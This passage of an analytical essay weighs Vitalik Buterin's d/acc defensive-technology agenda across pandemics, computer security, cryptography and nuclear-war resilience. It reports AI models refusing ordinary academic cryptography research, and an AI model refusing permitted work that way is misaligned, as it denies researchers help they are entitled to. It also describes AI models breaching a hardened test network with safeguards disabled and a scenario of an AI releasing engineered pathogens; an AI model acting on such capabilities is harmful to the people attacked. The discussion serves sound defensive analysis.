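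A larger trial of portable HEPA filters found no benefit. Alastair Hay and colleagues at the University of Bristol compared 48 British care homes that received filters with 47 that did not, following more than 1,100 residents between 2021 and 2024. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, they conclude that there is not enough evidence to justify buying the filters, and estimate that care homes in England could save £30 million a year by going without them.

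Several air-quality scientists told CIDRAP News that the trial was not a fair test of the filters. The researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters were in use at least 20% of the time, and staff mostly kept them on the lowest setting because of the noise. Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech separately calculated that the filters changed the air only once or twice an hour. One resident kept switching off the nearest filter because he disliked the cost of the electricity. Hay responds that the trial measured what filters do in real care homes, with all their difficulties.

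The trial is good evidence that handing out small filters achieves little, but poor evidence about the effects of properly cleaned air. The result is still a problem for d/acc, because protection that people run themselves works only if they keep running it.

The most striking figures come from the study with the weakest design. Kristensen and colleagues put far-UVC lamps in the common rooms of one Danish care facility and in both the common rooms and bedrooms of another, then compared the two with ten facilities that had no lamps. After adjustment for age, residents of the facility with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. In the facility that also had lamps in bedrooms, the reduction was 31%, and the uncertainty range included a doubling of these infections.

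More light should not be less effective, but with only one building in each treatment group and no random assignment, any other difference between the buildings can look like an effect of the lamps. The facility with the best result cleaned its common rooms every day, while the other one with lamps cleaned them weekly. The outcome also included urinary infections, which cleaner air is unlikely to prevent. The paper lists UV Medico, which made the lamps, among its authors' affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and want a randomized trial. They describe far-UVC as safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits, but they expanded their monitoring for ozone, a harmful gas that the lamps might produce.

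Two trials use dummy devices to remove some of these doubts. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial that installed 848 ultraviolet units, some with hidden filters that block the light, in 12 nursing homes. The homes swap between working and blocked units, and the trial is planned to run until April 2026. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* is comparing far-UVC lamps with identical-looking ones that emit only visible light, and will count infections over three years.

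A fourfold cut in transmission from better air is still a hope based on laboratory results. If air cleaning reduced R by only 9%, R in the 2042 example would end at 3 × 0.91 × 0.52 = 1.42, and about 79% of people would have to follow the protocol to bring it down to 1. Applying the Australian figure of 9% to R is crude, because a fall in infections inside one facility is not the same as a fall in R across a city. A small effect could also compound into a large one. If R were 9% lower everywhere during the early growth of an epidemic, the tenth round of infection would produce about 61% fewer new cases, a benefit that a trial inside a few buildings cannot measure.

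A homeowner can buy a purifier, but most people spend their days in buildings where an employer, a school or a landlord controls the air. Filtering that air doesn't require a central authority, though getting nearly every building to do it might, since owners pay for it and much of the benefit goes to other people. A building code would be the obvious tool, and it would give the government much less control over people's lives than a lockdown does.

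### Masks, home tests and the people who use them

Masks and home tests come closest to the ideal of protection that individuals control, but they also depend most on cooperation. A worker without sick pay may be unable to stay home after a positive test, however good the test is.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the virus, and a test catches 90% of infections but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Testing 10,000 people produces 9 correct positives and about 100 false ones, so a positive result is right only about 8% of the time. Once one person in 20 is infected, a positive result is right about 83% of the time. People will therefore find the protocol easiest to believe when the outbreak is already large and the best time to use it has passed. A second, independent test would help.

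The owner of the pocket air tester in Buterin's story also depends on whoever publishes its software updates, because they decide which viruses it looks for. Open-source code would let other groups check an update or issue their own. The testers share their readings so that a person with an immune condition can avoid risky venues, and Buterin proposes two ways to protect the people who contribute. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy adds enough random noise to hide any one person's readings. *d/acc* presents these as safeguards against reuse of the data, which matters because a network that tracks infections could otherwise be used to track people.

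### Vaccines from open instructions

In 2023 Buterin hoped that people everywhere could have a vaccine within a month of a pandemic starting, preferably one they could make locally and take as a nose spray. Even in that month, an outbreak could grow a lot. If each round of infection takes five days, new cases grow 729-fold in 30 days when each case infects 3 others on average, but only 34-fold when each infects 1.8. Clean air that reduced transmission by that much would therefore help even if it could not stop the disease.

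Balvi is Buterin's main attempt to bring this about. It grew out of a large, unsolicited gift of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, that he received in 2021. It has funded vaccines, cheap molecular tests, better masks and Long Covid research, all on condition that the work be open source. Such projects have trouble attracting ordinary investors because anyone may copy the results.

Balvi's most advanced vaccine project is PVX-001, a Covid vaccine from the Indian company PopVax, which reports $20 million in funding for it from Balvi and the Gates Foundation. *PopVax Goes Clinical*, by the company's founder, Sankaran (2026), explains how the vaccine works. It contains messenger RNA, genetic instructions that cells use to make a protein. The proteins assemble into a ball covered with copies of the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells. Other vaccines already use such balls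 because they provoke a strong immune response, but these vaccines are slow to make. Merck's Gardasil 9 can take up to four years. PopVax's production process takes a week because the patient's cells make the balls.

In mice, a version for the original strain produced more than 20 times as many neutralizing antibodies as the same dose of RNA from an approved first-generation vaccine. The first two human volunteers received doses in Melbourne on August 31, 2026, and by October 6 the team had dosed 14 of a planned 36, with no serious adverse events. A trial of this size can detect common side effects and give early data on immune response, but it cannot show whether the vaccine prevents disease.

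The vaccine is not open yet either, though Sankaran promises to release it once this trial ends. Under the terms quoted in *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax* (Bastian, 2026), PopVax will publish design and manufacturing information and will not enforce its patents and other rights against anyone making vaccines for betacoronaviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind Covid, SARS and MERS. This exemption would not cover a laboratory using the same technology against a new influenza virus. PopVax is also developing other vaccines and wants to earn substantial revenue, so it has reason to keep the exemption narrow.

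Buterin has cited PVX-001 as an example of d/acc in practice. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*, he wrote that open-source vaccines let the whole world take part in making them and understanding their medical properties. Publishing the recipe is better than keeping it secret, but a factory still needs ingredients, trained staff and sterile equipment, and a regulator has to approve what it makes. PopVax produces its doses in a specialized plant in Hyderabad. The 2042 story, in which any modern medical facility can make vaccines, depends on much simpler equipment.

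Countries can also make vaccines locally without making the recipe public. Bastian describes a government-funded program in which the company EyeGene is testing an mRNA vaccine to make South Korea self-sufficient. EyeGene hopes to apply for approval in 2029. This approach spreads production among countries and leaves each government in charge of its own supply. Public funding can be unreliable too, since the US government awarded money for PopVax's trial and then apparently canceled it.

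Nose sprays are still at an early stage. None of the 35 people in a trial of a nasal Covid vaccine from the American company Castlevax had a severe reaction, but signs of immunity were inconsistent. A second trial had recruited all 200 participants by July 2026.

If a vaccine can be produced in a week, testing becomes the bottleneck. Buterin's one-month target would work only if regulators accepted very little new evidence for vaccines built on an already tested platform, or if people took the vaccines without approval.

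### How much AI helps an attacker

All of these defenses would help against natural disease. Buterin worries more that biotechnology is making it easier to create a pathogen deliberately, and that a released virus, unlike a missile, does not show who sent it. Threatening retaliation therefore does little to deter an attack, which strengthens the case for protection that works regardless of who attacks.

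AI's effect on the danger is less clear. *how to solve ai biosecurity* opens with Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, visiting the White House in 2023. He brought test tubes of ingredients that someone with the right skills could use to start a pandemic, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration showed what a chatbot could tell an expert, but not whether a beginner could have done the laboratory work.

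In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about practical skill than a quiz, but it does not rule out a modest effect or cover people with training.

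The models have also improved since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. That is a reason for stronger safeguards, but it is compatible with the trial, because a company can stop relying on a model being harmless without having shown that a novice could succeed with it.

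### Screening DNA orders

Some of the best protection against a deliberate attack is hard to decentralize. One example is synthesis screening, which most researchers would hardly notice. Commercial suppliers of custom DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Laboratories order custom DNA routinely, and Buterin wrote in 2023 that a genetic sequence could go from design to delivery within five days.

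A malicious customer needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, so voluntary screening by responsible companies may just send the order elsewhere. Closing this gap requires a rule that binds every supplier, and probably also the makers of machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves. Somebody also has to maintain the list of the most dangerous sequences and limit access to it, since a public list would help attackers.

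Whoever keeps the list has power over those who depend on it, and could block a rival's legitimate research or learn what a company is working on. Cryptography could reduce the danger by letting a supplier check an order without revealing it, and independent bodies could share control of the list. These measures would not remove the need for a common rule.

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes that if an AI takes over equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the owner or operator of that equipment should be legally liable. This would give laboratories a reason to secure their machines without requiring a licensing agency. It would do little to stop a supplier from willingly filling a dangerous order, and a fine imposed after a pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm.

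Screening seems worth the power it gives an authority. That power covers only a small set of transactions, whereas the surveillance that Buterin fears would reach into everyone's daily life. A version of d/acc that ruled out screening would give up cheap protection to disperse power only slightly more.

### When nobody knows they are infected

A disease that spreads unnoticed because it causes no symptoms defeats the protocol in the 2042 story, which starts only when a tester recognizes the virus. Until then, nobody wears a mask or stays home, and R is 1.8 instead of 0.94. Clean air alone would have to prevent two-thirds of infections to stop the spread. It would do nothing against a disease like HIV, which is not airborne and spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981.

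In 2025, Buterin responded to a scenario in which an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading diseases in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and then uses a chemical spray to make them deadly. He argues that if enough places sequenced genetic material from their environment in real time, such diseases could not spread worldwide unnoticed, even if each was harmless until combined with something else. The argument is plausible because the diseases would still leave genetic traces, but the people reading the data would have the difficult job of raising the alarm over a sequence that had not yet made anyone sick.

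Buterin accepts that individuals cannot defend against pandemics on their own. He argues that saving more than "a small community of hobbyists" takes collective measures, and that these depend on local authorities, human or AI, that run physical security and are not all under the same control. "Decentralized" here means that many cities and countries have the power to act, and their residents would still have to trust whoever was in charge.

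## Defending computers and networks

People can do more to protect their own computers than to protect themselves from a pandemic. Testing sewage for pathogens requires a city to act, but anyone can encrypt a laptop, and the encryption works even if nobody else uses it. Buterin is correspondingly more hopeful about cybersecurity, which he argued in *My response to AI 2027* will strongly favor defense in the end. His argument relies on several techniques, each of which blocks some attacks but not others.

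### Containing a break-in

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files, memory and network connections it has permission to use. Web browsers run each site's code in one. A malicious page that exploits a flaw in the browser still cannot read the rest of the disk unless it also exploits a flaw in the sandbox. If one attacker in ten can exploit the browser, one in ten can exploit the sandbox, and the two abilities are independent, only one in a hundred can do both. Sandboxing does not protect what is already inside the sandbox, though, so an attacker who takes over a browser tab in which someone is logged in to a bank can reach the account without escaping.

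Secure hardware protects secrets even from someone holding the device. Many phones keep their encryption keys in a separate chip that will use a key but never hand it over. A six-digit passcode has only a million possibilities, which a fast computer could try in about a second if a thief could copy the phone's storage and guess elsewhere. When every guess has to go through a chip that allows ten attempts, a thief guessing at random has one chance in 100,000. (People who choose 123456 are less safe than that.)

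A computer's owner also has to trust its chip. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of most modern processors that let one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing, even when a sandbox was supposed to isolate them. Software updates helped, but nobody could repair the chips already sold. A manufacturer could also build a back door into a chip. In *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (2025), Buterin proposes hardware whose design anyone can read and whose production outsiders can check, though few people can buy anything like it today.

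### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification covers every input to a program, whereas testing can only show that the program works on the inputs tried. Engineers write a mathematical description of what the program should do, called a specification, and then construct a proof that the code meets it. A computer checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system, which a team in Australia finished verifying in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, and verifying it took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 30 million or more lines of Linux would take about 70,000 person-years. Engineers therefore combine verification with sandboxing, and verify only the small program that keeps the others apart. When DARPA tried this on an unmanned helicopter, professional hackers who started with control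 of one compartment of its software could not break out and reach the flight controls.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provides some of the best evidence that verification works. Compilers translate source code into instructions a processor can run. The researchers fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and found errors in all of them, including CompCert, which has a verified core. But CompCert's errors were in its unverified parts, and the researchers found no wrong translations by the verified core in about six years of computing time.

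Software that has been proved correct can still have bugs if the specification is wrong or the proof makes false assumptions about everything around the code. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. These came from mistaken assumptions about files, networks and other surrounding software, and from errors in the specifications and tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified. A proof that a bank transfers money only when a customer enters the right password also doesn't protect a customer whom a scammer has persuaded to enter it.

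AI should make verifying software much less work, since models now write very long computer-checked proofs in mathematics. This use of AI suits d/acc unusually well because people who run a proof checker don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or the company that owns the model. The checker accepts or rejects a proof on its steps alone. People still have to decide what the software should do.

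### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Most software has not been proven secure, so its safety depends on repairs. Somebody has to find a flaw, confirm it and tell the program's maintainers, who write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Every user then has to install it. Releasing the fix also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, released a fix for a serious flaw. The credit bureau Equifax failed to install it on one of its systems. Attackers entered that system in May and stole the personal data of about 147 million people.

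The earlier example of a system with 100 flaws assumed that defenders repair everything they find. Suppose they repair only a share s in time. If each side independently finds a share f of N flaws, defenders close sfN of them, and attackers can use

Nf(1 − sf).

As searching improves, f approaches 1 and the number of usable flaws approaches N(1 − s). The table gives the results for N = 100.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair 80% | Usable if they repair 50% |
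|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 75% | 19 | 30 | 47 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 50 |

When defenders repair 80% of the flaws they find, the number of usable flaws peaks at about 31 as the search improves, then falls to 20 and stays there. When they repair half or less, the number never falls, so giving both sides a better flaw finder only helps attackers.

The share s is also likely to drop as searching for flaws improves. A volunteer who can fix ten flaws a month will fix all the reported flaws if there are ten that month, but only a tenth of them if there are a hundred. For a device whose maker has stopped issuing updates, s is zero.

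Developers can also lower N by writing code with fewer flaws, which leaves fewer patches to install. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors, a common and dangerous kind of mistake, had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%. Its engineers had started writing new code in programming languages that prevent most of these errors.

### What AI has done for each side

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, tested whether AI could find and fix software flaws without human help. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for real flaws.

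Patching 43 out of 54 is a success rate of about 80%, but the organizers counted a patch once it passed their checks, without waiting for a maintainer to review it or for users to install it. No attackers were searching the same code, either. Although the contest is good evidence that writing repairs is becoming cheap, it shows very little about how many repairs would reach users before attackers exploit the flaws.

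In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

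Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. If that share held, 96 of the 100 flaws in the example would remain usable after both sides had searched everything.

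That comparison is too harsh on Glasswing in some ways, because the ledger is a snapshot that includes recent reports, maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and attackers have not necessarily found the same flaws. Even so, the difference between 80% and 4% suggests that defenders now lack enough people to review and release fixes. A funder who wants to favor defense would probably do more good by paying maintainers than by paying for more flaw-finding.

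In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Its researchers had the two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network, which they had hardened without planting any vulnerabilities. Both models took over the network in every completed run, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

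The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. More importantly, nobody was defending the network. A real company might notice an intruder in time to disconnect the affected machines. The institute's result shows how well these models get past static defenses, which are most of the protection many small organizations have.

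On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

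The agency can count only the attacks that someone noticed, so the stealthiest ones are missing. Its finding is still encouraging, because most organizations can take basic precautions such as updating promptly. But the finding may not stay true for long. The institute's network was hardened too, and models that could beat it already existed when the agency issued its warning. Once attackers can cheaply use equally capable models without safeguards, current good practice will probably not be enough unless someone is also watching the network.

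### How cryptography favors the defender

Encryption gives defenders an advantage that patching cannot match, because each extra bit in the key of a good cipher doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A billion machines that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 billion years on average to find a 128-bit key, while the user's phone encrypts or decrypts a message in a fraction of a second. The defense multiplier k is therefore enormous, and it grows with each added bit.

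In a 2016 essay on Ethereum's design, Buterin called cryptography one of very few fields in which conflict still heavily favors the defender. As an example, he said an average person can use elliptic-curve keys to hold off even a government. Elliptic curves are a family of equations used in much of the internet's encryption, many of its digital signatures, and Ethereum accounts.

RSA, an older method, shows where the advantage comes from. Its public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes about

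exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

steps for a number n. The user's work grows only with about the cube of the key's length. The table compares both with an 896-bit key.

| Key length in bits | User's work | Attacker's work |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 35 billion |
| 3,072 | 40 | 130 million billion |

The attacker's column is an extrapolation because the formula leaves out details of memory and hardware. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous site that tracks the subject, also gives 35 billion for a 2,048-bit key, the usual size today.

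The comparison starts at 896 bits because that is the size of the largest RSA number publicly known to have been factored. The record had been 829 bits since 2020. According to Cook's *New RSA number factored* (2026), Eric Lu announced on September 3 that he had factored an 862-bit challenge number. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit one with Claude on September 19 and published its two factors in *RSA-896* (2026).

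AI coding agents helped with both by adapting existing software to run on graphics chips. This made the work faster but involved no new mathematics, so difficulty still rises with key length as steeply as the table shows. If engineers made the method another thousand times faster, a 2,048-bit key would still be 35 million times as hard to break as the record key was. But Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organizations that own large numbers of such chips (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

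New mathematics is a bigger danger because it can change the formula. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme under consideration as a standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026), and the model needed about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, it cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Achieving this cost around $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. No production system used it, so the discovery did the public no harm and may have prevented a serious mistake.

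### What the US government and the AI companies announced

On December 2, 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that these advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

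The agencies want organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The move was already under way because a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up the move immediately. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in endorsing the government's advice. A day later NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the move.

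Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published the fullest account on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. They also moved the deadline for upgrading their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

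Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. On the day of the first announcement, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, guessed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He based this on the NSA telling operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, while not flagging RSA. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack would be urgent only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers.

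Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers, unlike most people, call a system "broken" if any attack on it is easier than expected, even one that nobody could run in practice. This fits Valsorda's reading, but both still rest on inference and hearsay.

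Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) said there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption in the everyday sense. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the AI companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some of the alarm also came from an unrelated paper that Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged the paper interesting but harmless to anything in use. Valsorda finds it mildly reassuring because it suggests that the AI companies have attacked the new standards and that this was the best they could do.

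### Whether the advantage is permanent

How much these discoveries matter depends on how fast the work needed for an attack grows with the length of the key. The best published attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve of n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^128 for a 256-bit curve. Suppose, as an illustration, that a new method needed only 2^(n/3). Breaking a 256-bit curve would then take about 2^85 steps, which would be within reach of a very rich attacker before long. Defenders could keep their advantage by moving to a 384-bit curve, which would bring the work back to 2^128 steps. Longer keys hardly help against a quantum computer, because the attacker's work grows about as slowly as the user's, so defenders would need encryption based on different mathematics.

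Buterin expects the milder outcome, saying that AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely but that some systems may need longer keys, which would reduce performance, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026). This is plausible for the weaknesses disclosed so far, since the NSA still accepts the larger curves as a stopgap. But it weakens his 2016 claim that keys hold off governments, which is now true only if someone keeps replacing the keys.

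No one has proved that the factoring, elliptic-curve and lattice problems used in cryptography are hard for every possible method. The one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once, is provably unbreakable, but the two parties have to share the key in advance, which makes it impractical for most purposes. Confidence in other schemes comes from the failure of skilled people to break them. AI will test these schemes more severely. Some will be broken, and those that survive will deserve more trust.

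Replacing an encryption algorithm also cannot protect data that people have already sent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, if data must stay secret for x years, switching takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years, the data is at risk when x + y > z. Suppose a hospital switches in one year, its records must stay private for 20, and the old encryption lasts for 10. Attackers who collect the records it sends today will be able to read them for about half the time they should be secret.

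For new traffic, many programs can already use a hybrid that combines an elliptic-curve key with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to discourage hybrids but now accepts them, which Valsorda takes as a sign that the agency is in a hurry. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote an update, are harder to change. An attacker who can forge the old kind of signature can get into any device that still accepts it from anyone. Rushed changes can also cause failures. Soghoian worries about an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

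### Who gets protected first

Giving the strongest tools to a few organizations first is justified because when the maintainers of a popular program repair it, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside Project Glasswing. Publishing the tool would have given it to attackers at the same time as defenders. Glasswing's head start was also short, because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards.

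Securing shared software protects only the organizations that use it. When a large technology company secures its products, a hospital's own aging scheduling program remains as vulnerable as before, and attackers who find the company too hard to breach may turn to the hospital. The hospital would need early access itself, or someone to secure the program for it. Choosing participants by how many people depend on them makes sense for the first weeks, but it leaves out organizations that are both easy to attack and unable to pay.

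With encryption, how early people could protect themselves depended on when they learned of the weaknesses. The AI companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer, according to VandeHei, while the public learned of the weaknesses in December. Companies in those talks could start replacing vulnerable systems earlier. Even now, ordinary users can do little except keep their software up to date, as *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises, and depend on their suppliers for the rest.

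Buterin has called for open disclosure. The argument for it is strong when people can learn from a discovery what to stop using. Because Anthropic's researchers showed HAWK's designers the flaw, the designers could withdraw it, and independent experts could check the claim. The argument against disclosure is that publishing a working attack on a curve used across the internet would help thieves long before most organizations could switch. But the government could name the affected algorithms and keep the method secret. Valsorda used the NSA's own instructions to work out within hours which algorithms were probably affected. A capable foreign intelligence service surely could too, so the people left guessing are mainly those who need to plan an upgrade.

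Restrictions on research could widen the gap. VandeHei reported that the administration asked the companies to pause work on breaking encryption. Reuters confirmed that all three companies had paused, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*. The NSA disputes reports that it requested the pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The pause is therefore better established than who requested it.

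Academics may be affected most. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the cryptographer Paul Grubbs writes that AI models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary research, including some requests the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the NSA could end up stifling independent cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If she is right, refusing to help academics mostly means that fewer people will check the new standards on everyone's behalf.

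Decentralized systems are particularly hard to upgrade. A company can replace the encryption on its own servers, and a browser maker can update most users' browsers within days. Ethereum and Bitcoin accounts also rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve, though not one of those Valsorda names, and it isn't public whether the new attack applies to that curve. If it does, developers can offer a safer kind of account, but owners will have to move their money themselves. Owners who have lost their keys can't do this, so anyone able to run the attack could take their money.

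## Resilient infrastructure and defenses against deception

Secure computers still need electricity and a network connection, and encryption does not stop people from believing false messages. Buterin's physical and information domains cover these problems. In the physical domain, he ranks resilient infrastructure above missile shields because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.

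### Hunger after a nuclear war

Research on food supply supports Buterin's claim about the number of indirect deaths, but only partly supports his account of their cause. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

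The table gives three of the scenarios behind these estimates. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock.

| War | Soot (million metric tons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Would there be enough if the world shared its food evenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | Yes |
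| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | Only if people ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | No |

In every nuclear war scenario, hunger kills many more people than the bombs do. In the smallest war, the world still grows enough food, but people starve because it doesn't reach them, as Buterin argues. In the largest, crop production falls by about 90%, and no supply chain could make up for that.

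These figures are very uncertain. Reisner and colleagues, whom *Extinction of the human species* also cites, expect fires to produce and spread less soot, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the steps from explosion to famine and finds that each one adds uncertainty. For example, modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and the committee thinks countries would more likely use about half of their weapons than all of them.

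A nuclear war that produced less soot would still endanger supply chains. The National Academies warn that damage in one place could spread through trade, finance and communications, and the research review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* treats the collapse of trade as a separate problem from the cooling. Buterin's claim is plausible with or without a nuclear winter, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people would die from broken supply chains alone.

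Even if the claim is correct, it would not justify ranking resilience above interceptors, because stopping warheads would also prevent the fires that produce soot. In these models, cutting the soot from 150 million tons to 47 million would leave about 2.8 billion fewer people without food. The better argument for resilience is that interceptors would probably fail against thousands of warheads, and that stored food and local power would also help after an earthquake, a blockade or a volcanic eruption.

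### Local food and power

A country can grow plenty of food and still depend on imports to grow it. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how New Zealand could feed itself during a nuclear winter if all its trade ended. The country exports a great deal of food, but its only oil refinery closed in 2022, so farmers would need another way to power their tractors and trucks.

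Where it became too dark for most crops, people would need other foods, such as seaweed or sugar made from wood. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets for the 150-million-ton case, and its main uncertainties include the condition of industry, energy and trade. Some of these foods need factories, so a town would be least able to feed itself in the worst scenario.

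Locally generated power is harder to cut off than power from a few large sites. Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations, and a few of these can supply a whole city. An attacker would have to hit thousands of buildings to knock out a city's rooftop panels and batteries.

The panels produce much less power in winter. In Kyiv, one kilowatt of panels produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours a day in June but less than 1 in December. A satellite internet terminal that draws 60 watts uses about 1.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so a household would need about four large panels to run one through December. Soot in the atmosphere would cut the output further, so solar power is a much better defense against a bombed grid than against a nuclear winter.

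Owning equipment does not always mean controlling it, either. Solar panels need inverters to convert their output into household current. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. Equipment that works without an internet connection avoids this problem.

### Starlink in Ukraine

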